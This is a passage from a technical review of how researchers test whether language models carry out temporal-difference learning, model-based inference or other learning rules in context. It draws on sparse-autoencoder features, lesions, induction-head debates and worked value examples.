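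The wording of the prompt can change which rule fits best. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), language models played a game against an opponent. A reinforcement learning rule fitted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best under the normal prompt, but rules that model the opponent fitted better when the prompt asked for reasoning. In simulations, the reinforcement learning rule generally failed to reproduce the behaviour it had been fitted to, even though it had fitted that behaviour better than the other rules.

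A rule can predict choices well and still fail such a simulation, because it predicts each choice from the real record up to that point. If a learner repeats its last choice 90% of the time, a rule that always predicts a repeat with probability 0.9 gives the actual choices a typical probability of 72% without using any rewards. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested such a repetition rule on a task in which the better of two arms changed halfway through. The rule predicted choices reasonably well, but when it generated its own, it picked an arm at random and kept choosing it with a fixed probability, so it could not respond to the change.

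Running the same language model many times also differs from testing many people. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, the runs were so alike that the researchers could not meaningfully relate differences in fitted parameters to differences in behaviour. Two hundred runs of one model with one prompt can give a precise estimate for that prompt, but little evidence of how the model would respond to another.

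Some researchers avoid choosing the candidate rules in advance. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used an automated search for short programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The search can find rules that nobody thought to test, but several programs may still predict the same choices. Researchers can also compare a fitted rule with an open model's internal activity, as they did after fitting Q-learning to the choices of Llama 3 70B.

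## Prediction-error signals inside large language models

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, made that comparison by searching Llama 3 70B for features that behaved like the fitted Q-learner's TD errors. Nobody trained the model to compute a TD error, so finding one would suggest that something like the TD constructions can arise in a general-purpose model.

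### Searching for a matching feature

Llama has 80 layers, and each outputs a vector of 8,192 numbers for every token. A quantity such as an action value is often spread over many of these numbers, so it is hard to find directly. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer and each task. Its encoder turns a vector $h$ into a list $z$ of feature activations, none of them negative, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\tilde h$ from $z$. Training minimises

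$$\|h-\tilde h\|_2^2+\beta\,\|z\|_1^2,$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the activations and $\beta$ is 0.00001. The first term favours accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. In the two tasks with rewards, each autoencoder had room for 16,384 features, but only a few dozen stayed active.

The Q-learner received the same experience as Llama. For each layer, Demircan and colleagues picked the feature that correlated best with the learner's action values and the one that correlated best with its TD errors.

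The Q-learner updates its values once per step of the task, whereas in the constructions the TD errors of all recorded transitions change from layer to layer within one forward pass. A feature in Llama that matches the Q-learner's TD error would therefore show that Llama represents the error an ordinary learner would have at that point in the task, but not that its layers carry out successive TD updates.

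### The two-step task

This version of the two-step task was deterministic. Llama first chose left or right to enter an "apple" or an "orange" state, which earned no reward. It then chose left or right again for a reward. It played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random actions in the first seven episodes of each run. Llama often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

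The first choice distinguishes Q-learning from a myopic rule that uses only the immediate reward. Suppose the learner estimates that the apple state can bring 9 points but that the move to that state is worth only 4. The move earns no immediate reward, but with a discount of 0.99 its TD error is $0 + 0.99 \times 9 - 4 \approx 4.9$. A myopic learner would value the move at 0 and have no error.

Demircan and colleagues scored each rule by the negative log-probability it gave the choices, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, the myopic rule 2,864, and a rule that repeats past actions 5,745. Guessing would score about 3,190 on the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, or 4,160 if the score also includes the random opening actions.

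Q-learning's advantage was consistent across runs ($p = 0.001$) but small. If the scores cover only Llama's own choices, Q-learning gave those choices a typical probability of 55%, compared with 54% for the myopic rule. The repetition rule was a weak competitor because its strength was fixed. With an adjustable strength, it could have matched guessing when the strength was set to zero, so its score is little evidence about whether Llama tends to repeat itself. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding such a tendency to the Q-learner.

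To train the autoencoders, the researchers also recorded Llama's activity on two variants of the task in which the rewards or the transitions changed halfway through. The feature that best matched the TD error was in layer 34. Its correlation with the error was 0.58, so it accounts for about a third of the variance. The Q-learner averaged each update over the last four transitions. The researchers chose four partly because it matched Llama's internal activity, so the correlation is not a fully independent test.

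Switching off the TD feature before each choice reduced Llama's earnings and made Q-learning fit its choices less well. Switching off whichever feature in the same layer had the weakest correlation with the TD error did not worsen the fit. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 instead made features in later layers correlate less with both action values and TD errors.

These lesions show that Llama's choices depend on the feature, but not what the feature represents. The control feature may have had little effect on anything, so a better control would be an equally active feature that tracks, for example, the last reward. The lesion also took place at the moment of choice, so it could have impaired the use of values rather than their learning. Multiplying the feature's activation by −10 is even harder to interpret, because it creates negative activations that never occur naturally.

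### Prediction error or plain surprise

The feature might track surprise or the passage of time rather than TD error. If values start at zero and no reward is negative, most early TD errors are positive, and they shrink as the learner's value estimates improve. A feature that responded to any unexpected event, or that faded as the record grew, would also correlate with these errors.

In the variants where the rewards or transitions changed halfway through, the feature jumped at the change, which is evidence against a simple effect of time. Surprise would produce the same jumps, but a TD error, unlike surprise, is negative when things go worse than expected. An autoencoder feature cannot go below zero, so to track a TD error it would have to stay at some middle level and drop after a disappointment, or a second feature would have to represent negative errors. Demircan and colleagues show examples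 in which the feature and the error rise and fall together, but they don't report a separate correlation for disappointments.

### Predicting another agent's moves

In the second task, Llama read the records of 50 Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid and predicted their actions. The agents received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. Llama's predictions improved as the record grew, but it could have learned to make them from the actions alone. Demircan and colleagues therefore replaced the rewards with random ones and left the actions unchanged. Llama predicted the same actions less well, so it did use the rewards. Removing the rewards also made its later predictions worse, though only by a few percentage points.

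The researchers chose four features from different layers in the second half of the network, each correlated with the TD error at 0.75 or higher. Switching off all four clearly reduced the accuracy of Llama's predictions, while switching off the least correlated features in the same layers had very little effect.

In a further control, Llama's features correlated less with the errors of a Q-learner given random rewards than with those of one given the real rewards. This control can't rule out a feature that only tracks time. Random rewards keep causing large errors until the end, whereas the errors from real rewards fade as the agent learns its route, so a feature that faded over time would also match them better.

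They also tested a look-up rule that copies the action taken in the same state during the best episode so far. In the original grid, its predictions were very similar to Llama's. In a seven-by-seven grid where each episode began in a random square, Llama still learned to predict the agent's actions, but the look-up rule stayed near chance. Llama's features also correlated better with the Q-learner's values than with the look-up values, especially in the larger grid.

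Llama can handle new starting squares, which is good evidence that it does more than replay the best episode. But a planner that learned the layout of the grid could also do this, and Demircan and colleagues did not compare Llama with such a planner in either task with rewards.

### The successor representation

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk of 401 words, each naming one of 15 nodes in a graph, and predicted the next word at each step. The graph had three communities of five nodes, joined by a few links. Every node had four neighbours, so a perfect predictor would be right 25% of the time. Llama reached this ceiling after about 100 steps and averaged 24.3%.

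TD learning can work without rewards if the learner predicts future states instead. The result is the successor representation, a table of how often the agent should expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(S_t=s')\;\middle|\;S_0=s\right].$$

In the earlier two-state loop, an agent that starts in A is in A at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. With a discount of 0.5, this gives $M(A,A) = 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + \dots = 1.33$, and similarly $M(A,B) = 0.67$. Multiplying each entry by the reward for leaving that state (0 for A, 1 for B) and adding the results gives A's value, 0.67. If the rewards change, multiplying the same table by the new rewards gives the new values.

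The TD error is now a list with one entry per state:

$$\delta = \mathbf{1}_{S_t} + \gamma M(S_{t+1},\cdot) - M(S_t,\cdot),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{S_t}$ has a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere.

Llama's features correlated better with the successor representation (0.62) than with a table of immediate transition probabilities (0.49). The gap was larger for the error signals, with correlations of 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for a measure of surprise based on the transition table. From about layer 20, a linear decoder could identify the nodes that link communities. These nodes have four neighbours like every other node, so Llama must represent more than the number of links.

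The low correlation with surprise is the most direct evidence against the surprise explanation, although it comes from the task without rewards. The TD error contains a 1 for the current state, so even a feature that only registered the current word would correlate with the error to some extent, which may explain part of the gap.

The comparison between the two tables shows that Llama represents more than immediate transitions, but not that it learned this through TD. If $T$ is the table of transition probabilities, then

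$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2T^2 + \dots = (I-\gamma T)^{-1}.$$

A model-based learner could count transitions to estimate $T$ and compute the same $M$ from it.

Switching off the best TD feature, in layer 64, reduced next-word accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Each neighbour is the right answer a quarter of the time, so the share of predictions naming a real neighbour fell from about 97% to 76%. Features in later layers also correlated less with the successor representation, and the communities became harder to see in the next layer's activity. But features correlated with the TD error soon reappeared in later layers. Demircan and colleagues report no control lesion for this task.

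The researchers repeated most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, and the grid and graph results were similar. In the two-step task, both models did worse than Llama, and the Q-learner predicted their choices less accurately, yet the correlations with features were about as strong. A model can thus contain a feature that resembles a TD error without learning the task well, so the lesions are more important evidence than the correlations. They report lesions only for Llama.

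Demircan and colleagues also acknowledge that their autoencoders are specific to each task, so the study does not show that one TD feature serves all three. They note, too, that the study does not trace the circuit that would compute the error from a reward and two values. They ask whether these features could be produced by induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

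### Graph-shaped activity without TD learning

Induction heads have been central to a dispute over a similar graph task. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks over unrelated words arranged in a four-by-four grid. As the walk grew longer, the average internal vectors of the 16 words came to form a visible grid. Park and colleagues measured this with an energy,

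$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and they suggest that the model in effect minimises it to discover the structure. They argue against simple copying because accuracy did not follow the curve for a learner that answers perfectly once a word has appeared once or twice. That leaves open a copier that improves gradually.

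Andy Arditi argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) that copying can explain Llama's predictions. Any word that followed the current one earlier in the walk is a neighbour, so copying it always gives a valid answer. Llama's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 40% when Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads, and to about 30% without the 32 heads that attend most to the previous token. Switching off 32 random heads lowered it only to about 85%.

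Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the grid shape, but removing the induction heads did not. Arditi explains this by saying that previous-token heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors was enough to produce a grid. It is less clear why the model's grid appears only late in the walk, since the heads work from the beginning.

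One round of mixing multiplies the vectors by $I + T$, which, apart from the discount, gives the first two terms of the successor representation. Repeated mixing would add longer paths. Mixing might therefore produce something like the successor representation that Demircan and colleagues found, without any prediction error. In a graph where every node has the same number of neighbours, mixing, low energy and the successor representation share the same main directions of variation, so they look the same in a two-dimensional picture. Copying would also be enough to reach the 25% ceiling in the community graph.

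The grid may still contribute to the predictions. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reports that removing the three directions that held most of the grid lowered accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Removing the grid directions and switching off the two strongest copying heads together lowered accuracy more than either did alone, so neither mechanism fully accounts for the other. However, the grid directions also help to distinguish the words themselves, so removing them may have erased more than the words' arrangement.

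In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same words. With equal amounts of each, both shapes appeared in separate directions of Llama's activity. They expected copying to produce a single blend instead. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activity to the model's activity on a ring prompt produced about 45% of the full shift toward grid predictions, while random directions had almost no effect. They conclude that the model both copies and infers the overall structure, in parallel.

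Copying activity at the final position from a grid run into a ring run also moved the predictions almost completely. This result is less informative because, late in the network, that activity already contains most of the answer. The copying also raised the scores of links absent from the ring prompt, but the grid walk had probably included those links.

A model may represent the layout but be unable to use that representation for anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation inert for a task if it can be decoded but doesn't influence the response. The three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B they tested reliably continued a walk when it was already part of the model's own reply. The models often failed when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer,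 although their vectors reflected the layout just as well.

In another test, the models had to infer a rule such as "two squares down" from examples. They scored only about 40% on a four-by-four grid, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates. Leading reasoning models also could not apply such rules reliably. Similarly, a model could have a value feature without being able to use it.

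### Uncertainty and future options

Exploration needs quantities besides values and errors. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) compared people and language models on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to create new ones. In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average, compared with 25 for Llama 3.1 70B, 35 for GPT-4o and 177 for the reasoning model o1.

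Pan and colleagues measured an element's uncertainty as $\sqrt{\log T/(n+1)}$, where $T$ is the number of attempts so far and $n$ is how often the player has used the element. This closely resembles a UCB bonus. They also estimated each element's "empowerment", the range of further discoveries it makes possible. Most models favoured uncertain elements but largely ignored empowerment, whereas people and o1 used both.

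A study using sparse autoencoders found a feature in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 70B that correlated with uncertainty at 0.73, and one in layer 72 that correlated with empowerment at 0.55. Features in layer 1 predicted the model's choices best. It concludes that the model decides before it has worked out which elements have the most potential.

The evidence for this timing is weak. The uncertainty score depends only on the number of attempts and how often an element has been used, so an early feature that counts words in the prompt would match it. A feature in layer 1 can also predict a choice because the model tends to choose certain words, even if later layers determine the choice. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most moves invalid, so it damaged the model's general ability to play the game. Switching off the empowerment feature had a more selective effect, further reducing the model's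 already slight use of empowerment.

DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons in writing, performed about as well as humans. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, with hints about strategy, raised its average to only 43 elements, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

Demircan and colleagues examined Llama at the token just before each choice. A reasoning model, however, may write thousands of tokens between reading the record and choosing. In those tokens it can list past rewards, compare averages and rule out failed actions. The learning then takes place over many forward passes, as in the chain-of-thought theorem of Xie and colleagues, and a value feature at the final token might only reflect a conclusion the model has already written down.

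*Reward Is Enough*, by Song and colleagues, shows how much a model can improve when each new prompt lists all its earlier answers and the numerical reward each one received. On the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems at least once in 50 rounds, compared with 49% for choosing the best of many independent answers. The rewards were GPT-4.1's own estimates of whether each step could still lead to 24. Performance fell when the researchers set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt.

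The models therefore used both the rewards and the longer record. But in the most successful version, the prompt supplied part of the exploration strategy by alternating between asking for a new kind of answer and asking for the best possible one. A model could also improve by revising its highest-scoring answer, without computing a TD error.

Rewards had a smaller advantage when the model already reasoned at length. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-32B solved in two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answers in words, and in Reflexion it writes a reflection on each attempt.

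| Method | AIME, no reasoning | AIME, reasoning | HMMT, no reasoning | HMMT, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 22.5 | 66.6 | 9.1 | 52.0 |
| Self-Refine | 43.3 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Reflexion | 33.3 | 70.0 | 23.3 | 60.0 |
| Listed rewards | 46.7 | 80.0 | 33.3 | 60.0 |

Without written reasoning, listing rewards worked best in both competitions. With reasoning, Self-Refine was slightly ahead on AIME and Reflexion tied on HMMT. A reasoning model may therefore improve over repeated rounds largely by reconsidering its earlier work, which doesn't require numerical rewards.

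Song and colleagues also examined attention heads in Qwen3-32B during a creative-writing task. In 597 of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers, attention to an earlier answer correlated significantly with its reward, compared with about 100 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to good answers and others to bad ones. Answers tend to improve over the rounds, so some of these correlations could reflect how recent an answer is rather than its reward. Attending to rewards is only a first step towards computing a prediction error.

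A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of the algorithm it uses. On one attempt in *Little Alchemy 2*, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed dozens of earlier combinations, then combined city and water to try to make a port. Pan and colleagues found that only the last sentence of its reasoning helped explain the choice.

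## How to tell the candidate algorithms apart

In a standard textbook example, the four learning rules give different estimates of the value of a state, A. The example has two states, A and B, eight episodes and no discounting. One episode starts in A, moves to B with no reward and ends with no reward. Six episodes start in B and end at once with a reward of 1, and one starts in B and ends at once with a reward of 0.

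The record contains one visit to A, with a return of 0, so the Monte Carlo estimate of A's value is 0. A model-based learner estimates from the record that A always leads to B without a reward and that B gives a reward of 1 with probability 6/8, so it values both states at 0.75. Batch TD, repeated until the values stop changing, also reaches 0.75. A Bayesian learner that knows A leads to B without a reward, and has a uniform prior over the probability that B gives a reward, values both states at $(6+1)/(8+2) = 0.7$.

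The Bayesian answer depends on its assumptions. With a much weaker prior, it would be close to 0.75. A learner who assumed that episodes from A have their own chance of reward, with a separate uniform prior, would have only one failure as evidence and would answer 1/3.

A TD network's answer depends on its depth. In the linear-attention construction of Wang and colleagues, every value starts at 0 and each layer makes one batch update. With one-hot features and a step size of 1, the values are:

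| Layers | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the first layer, the TD errors equal the rewards, and the step from A had no reward. A one-layer TD network therefore gives the Monte Carlo value for A, while a very deep one gives the fitted model's value. A's value rises slowly with depth because only one of the nine recorded steps starts at A. At 24 layers, the value happens to match the Bayesian answer.

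Some of these coincidences disappear if we also ask for the value of B, which is 0.7 for the Bayesian learner and 0.75 for the 24-layer network. Changing the last reward in A's episode from 0 to 1 removes more of them. The value of A is then 1 for Monte Carlo, 0 for one layer of TD, 0.8 for the Bayesian learner, and 0.875 for both the fitted model and converged TD.

### Why batch TD ends at the fitted model's values

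The last two still agree, and they would agree on any other record. When each state has its own value, batch TD stops changing $V(s)$ once the errors from all visits to $s$ add up to zero:

$$\sum_{t:\,S_t=s}\bigl[R_{t+1}+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(s)\bigr]=0 .$$

Dividing by the number of visits $N(s)$ and rearranging gives

$$V(s)=\hat r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s)\,V(s'),$$

which is the equation that the model-based learner solves. TD never calculates the transition frequencies $\hat p$, but they enter through the sum, because a next state that came up more often contributes more terms.

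The match can begin well before the end point. In the softmax construction of Xie and colleagues, when each state attends almost entirely to its own visits, one layer computes

$$V_{l+1}(s)=V_l(s)+\frac{1}{N(s)}\sum_{t:\,S_t=s}\bigl[R_{t+1}+\gamma V_l(S_{t+1})-V_l(s)\bigr]=\hat r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s)\,V_l(s').$$

The right-hand side is one round of value iteration on the fitted model. In the example, B reaches 0.75 after one layer and A reaches it after two, whichever of the two names we give the method. To tell the two apart, we would have to find out whether the network represents transition probabilities separately from the values.

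Testing final value estimates therefore can't distinguish converged TD from a fitted model, however many records the test uses. Testing greedy choices can't either, because equal values lead to equal choices. The other rules also become harder to separate as the record grows. If B had given a reward on 600 of 800 visits, the Bayesian estimate would be 0.749, and with enough visits to A, the Monte Carlo estimate would also approach the true value. The most informative records are short and lopsided, like the example.

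Shared features are an exception. Suppose a learner has only one adjustable number $w$ and must value A at $w$ and B at $2w$. Batch TD then settles at $w = 12/31$, which gives A a value of about 0.39. A Monte Carlo fit by least squares gives A a value of 0.36, and a model that counts states still gives 0.75. But a model that predicts the next state's feature from the current one, fitted by least squares, also gives 12/31. Behaviour can therefore rule out a model that counts states without ruling out every kind of model.

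### What each rule predicts

The next table lists tests that change the record, the training tasks or the network, and gives the value of A that each rule predicts. "TD" means the linear construction with enough layers to converge. The versions of the fitted model and the Bayesian learner used here combine the evidence only when the query arrives.

| Test | Monte Carlo | TD | Fitted model | Bayesian |
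|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read out A's value layer by layer | 0 throughout | 0, 0.07, 0.15, rising to 0.75 | Nothing, then 0.75 | Nothing, then 0.7 |
| Move A's episode from first to last | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Change the last reward in A's episode to 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| Add two late episodes in which B pays 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Add a late episode in which A ends at once with a reward of 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | Depends on its prior for transitions |
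| Train on tasks in which B rarely pays | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Stop the query reading the steps from B | 0 | 0.75 | No estimate | 0.5, from the prior |
| Stop A's recorded step reading the steps from B | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Switch off the TD errors after the first layer | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.7 |

Five of the tests in the first six rows require only choosing inputs, outputs or training tasks. The other, the layer-by-layer readout, requires access to the network's internal vectors. Only that readout and the tests in the last three rows can distinguish TD from the fitted model.

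Reordering the episodes mainly identifies one-pass TD, a different form of TD that goes through the record once and updates after each step, as the Q-learners fitted to language models do. With a step size of 0.5, this learner values A at 0 if A's episode comes first, because B has no value yet. If A's episode comes after the six payments and the failure, A ends at 0.25. The late episodes from B separate the same two forms of TD, since a one-pass learner doesn't change A's value until it visits A again. Researchers should move whole episodes in this test, because shuffling single steps destroys the evidence that A led to B. They should also compare the size of any order effect with what one-pass TD predicts, because a small effect may come from imperfect training.

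A late change of transition, unlike a change of reward, can help show whether a network stores the transitions in its weights or estimates them from the record. The Bayesian learner in the example is certain that A leads to B, so an episode that ends right after A contradicts its beliefs. A network that stores the transitions should also handle that episode badly, but one that estimates them should adjust.

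In the row on training tasks, the new prior is equivalent to ten earlier outcomes, two of them payments, so the Bayesian estimate becomes $(6+2)/(8+10) = 0.44$. A shallow TD network could show a similar shift if it had learned in training to start from a typical value instead of 0. Longer records with the same proportion of payments can separate the two explanations, because the effect of a prior shrinks as the record grows, whereas the effect of a starting value shrinks as layers are added.

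Together, the two reading tests distinguish the linear construction from a planner that works at decision time. In the linear construction, the query for A reads only the token for the step that left A, which has already picked up B's value. Blocking the query's access to the steps from B therefore has no effect, while blocking that token's access to them leaves A's value at 0. In the planner, blocking the query's access has an effect and blocking the token's access does not. The attention lesions in mazes blocked only the query's access.

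Fang and Rajan also ran the opposite test, allowing the query to read only selected tokens. In the last layer of the maze network, tokens that involved the current state were enough for a normal output. When the current state lay on the route from the root to the reward, tokens for steps in either direction along that route were enough, but other tokens weren't. This test locates the stored information more precisely than blocking does, because a network with several copies of a fact can still work when one is blocked.

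The lesion in the final row should affect A's value much more than B's. Without TD errors after the first layer, A's value drops to 0, while B's falls only from 0.75 to 0.67 because it depends almost entirely on B's own rewards. If switching off a supposed error signal damages both values equally, the signal probably does something more general than carry TD errors.

### When rival variables move together

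To find an error signal to lesion, researchers usually look for a feature that correlates with the TD error, as they did in Llama. This correlation is weak evidence when other variables vary with the error. Suppose B's value has settled at 0.75. A reward of 1 then gives an error of 0.25, and a reward of 0 gives −0.75. Any variable that depends only on which reward arrived is perfectly correlated with the error, either positively or negatively. That includes the reward itself and the surprise (the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability).

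Adding records in which B's value is 0.25 helps separate error from surprise. A reward of 1 now gives an error of 0.75 and is surprising, whereas before it gave an error of 0.25 and was expected. If the four combinations of value and reward are equally common, the correlation between error and surprise falls to zero. The correlation between error and reward is still 0.89, so a feature that only registers reward would also correlate strongly with the error. A better test is to regress the feature on the reward and the earlier value together. For a TD error, the two coefficients should be equal in size, positive for the reward and negative for the earlier value, whereas for a feature that only registers reward, the coefficient on the earlier value should be about zero.

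Neuroscientists had the same problem with recordings from the striatum, a brain region that many studies had linked to action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that these studies had at least one of two flaws. The first was that even weak correlations over time in a neuron's activity could make the neuron seem to represent an action value. The second was that the experiments couldn't separate action values from other decision variables.

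The first flaw arises because values change slowly as an animal learns, and neural activity also drifts slowly. Two unrelated drifting series often correlate over a single session, and treating each trial as independent makes the correlation look far more reliable than it is. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* describes how Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein controlled for this by comparing a neuron's activity with behaviour from other sessions. A correlation with behaviour from the neuron's own session counts only if it is stronger than the correlations with behaviour from other sessions.

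The equivalent for a transformer is to compare a feature's activity in one run with the values or errors from other runs. A feature that tracks position in the record should match these about as well as it matches those from its own run. The runs need different reward histories, because if values rise the same way in every run, a real value feature will also match the other runs and the control will wrongly reject it.

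### One set of predictions, several circuits

A network may have more than one way to match an ideal rule on every output. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show this for estimating transitions, which is half of what a fitted model needs. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, each with ten states. A network could generalise by counting what followed each state in the sequence, or it could memorise the training chains and use the sequence to recognise which one it was seeing. Each approach also had a cruder version that used only how often each state occurred.

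Gibson and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with those of four ideal predictors, one for each strategy, and then examined the networks' attention. When a network counted transitions, its second attention layer acted as an induction head. When it recognised chains, that layer spread its attention over the whole sequence and averaged the pairs of neighbouring states into one vector. The last feed-forward network then decoded this vector. Copying the vector from one chain's sequence into another's made the network predict according to the first chain.

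Outputs and mechanisms agree in the cases so far, but Gibson and colleagues also built a smaller network that could only average and decode, so it could not form an induction head. With enough training chains and an averaged vector of roughly 100 numbers or more, it approached the same optimal predictions as counting. The large vector matters because ten states have 100 transition probabilities. Comparing outputs would not distinguish the two networks. Making attention uniform in the second layer should distinguish them, because it would disable an induction head but leave an averaging circuit intact.

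The number of chains in the training data affected which mechanism the networks used. With fewer than about 94 chains, they learned to recognise chains without first learning to count transitions. With more, they learned to count transitions first, but many later switched to recognising chains. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this switching would stop only at around 7,000 chains. A test result may therefore apply to one stage of training and one set of tasks rather than to an architecture.

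Internal tests can be ambiguous too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. One test, an interchange intervention, copies the internal activity that supposedly holds a variable from one input's run into another's and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. More than one algorithm passed with a perfect score, and a single algorithm could fit several parts of the same network.

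In the A-and-B task, an interchange intervention might copy the activity for B's value from a record in which reward follows B 25% of the time. Under Monte Carlo, A's value would not change. Under TD or the fitted model, it would fall to 0.25, provided the copied activity is inserted before the network calculates A's value. That fall would show that the network uses B's value to calculate A's, but not how it obtained B's value.

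XOR has only four possible inputs, so it rules out few explanations. A reinforcement learning task with many possible records should rule out more, but there are also more candidate algorithms. Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting any explanation that predicts and controls a network's behaviour, adopting stricter criteria, or requiring several complementary tests. For TD, the complementary tests might be the layer-by-layer readout, the pair of reading tests and the selective lesion, since a rival algorithm that passes one by accident is less likely to pass all three.

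*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that compares the internal representations of two networks to determine whether they share an algorithm, without identifying that algorithm. The method could be useful for studying in-context reinforcement learning, because the hand-written constructions provide networks whose algorithms are already known.

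### Mixtures

A network might also combine several rules. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, modelled transformers as weighted averages of two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor $M$ considers only the tasks seen in training. The generalising predictor $G$ considers the whole distribution from which those tasks came. They located a network $h$ between the two by

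$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two sets of predictions. The result is 0 for a network identical to $G$ and 1 for one identical to $M$.

Suppose that in every training task B paid either 25% or 75% of the time. After six payments in eight visits, the memorising predictor $M$ gives nearly all its weight to the 75% chance and predicts 0.744, while $G$ with a uniform prior predicts 0.7 and the fitted model predicts 0.75. $M$ and the fitted model are nearly indistinguishable here, although $M$ could never represent a chance of 90%. After eight payments in eight visits, the predictions differ clearly, with $M$ predicting 0.75, $G$ 0.9 and the fitted model 1.

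A network that answered 0.72 on the first record could be a mixture with about 46% of the weight on $M$, in which case it should answer 0.83 on the second. A mixture can reproduce any single answer between those of its two components, so the evidence for it has to come from records that were not used to choose the weight. Wurgaft and colleagues provided this kind of evidence. After they fitted three parameters to part of their data, their model predicted the outputs of networks trained for other lengths of time or on other numbers of tasks, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 in linear regression.

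A relative distance of 0.5 can mean that a network is halfway between $M$ and $G$, or that it is equally far from both because it does something else entirely. Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances, which distinguish these cases. Their weight also stays the same for every record once training ends, so it would not describe the random-walk network of Baumgartner and colleagues, which changed its method as its record grew. Fitting the weight separately for each record length would reveal such a change.

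A mixture of rules can also give the same values as a single rule. In the original example, batch TD($\lambda$) values A at $0.75(1-\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 0.375, as does an equal mixture of Monte Carlo and converged TD. If the last reward in A's episode is changed to 1, both give 0.94. Longer episodes can tell them apart. When A leads to B and B to a third state C, TD($\lambda$) uses the current value of C directly in its estimate for A, whereas the mixture uses only the value of B and the final return.

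### Strategies outside the four rules

Comparing a network with a fixed list of rules always produces a best match, even if the network follows none of them. The clearest case is Fang and Rajan's networks, which appeared to use angles in grids and route tags in mazes. In a maze with 127 states, only six require a move to the left or right child. In nearly all the others the best move is back to the parent, and the network had a strong bias towards that move. An agent that always went back would choose correctly in about 95% of states without learning anything about the reward. Almost any rule would therefore look accurate when averaged over all states, so the rules have to be compared on the six exceptions.

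Another check is whether performance from a state depends on when that state appeared in the record. Fang and Rajan gave their network and a tabular Q-learner the same 800 steps of maze experience. The two did about equally well from states that appeared before a reward. The Q-learner did worse from states that appeared only after the last reward, because it spreads values backwards along recorded moves, and no recorded moves led from those states to the reward. The network seems to have inferred that moves can be reversed. TD, Monte Carlo and models that only count transitions don't account for this, but a planner that assumed reversible moves would.

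To detect a strategy that isn't among the candidates, researchers need to estimate how predictable the network's choices are. They can train a flexible predictor on the same records and compare its accuracy on new records with that of the best candidate rule. If the flexible predictor does much better, the network is responding to something in the records that the rule leaves out. Researchers can look for the missing strategy in the records where the two differ most, though the comparison alone doesn't identify it.
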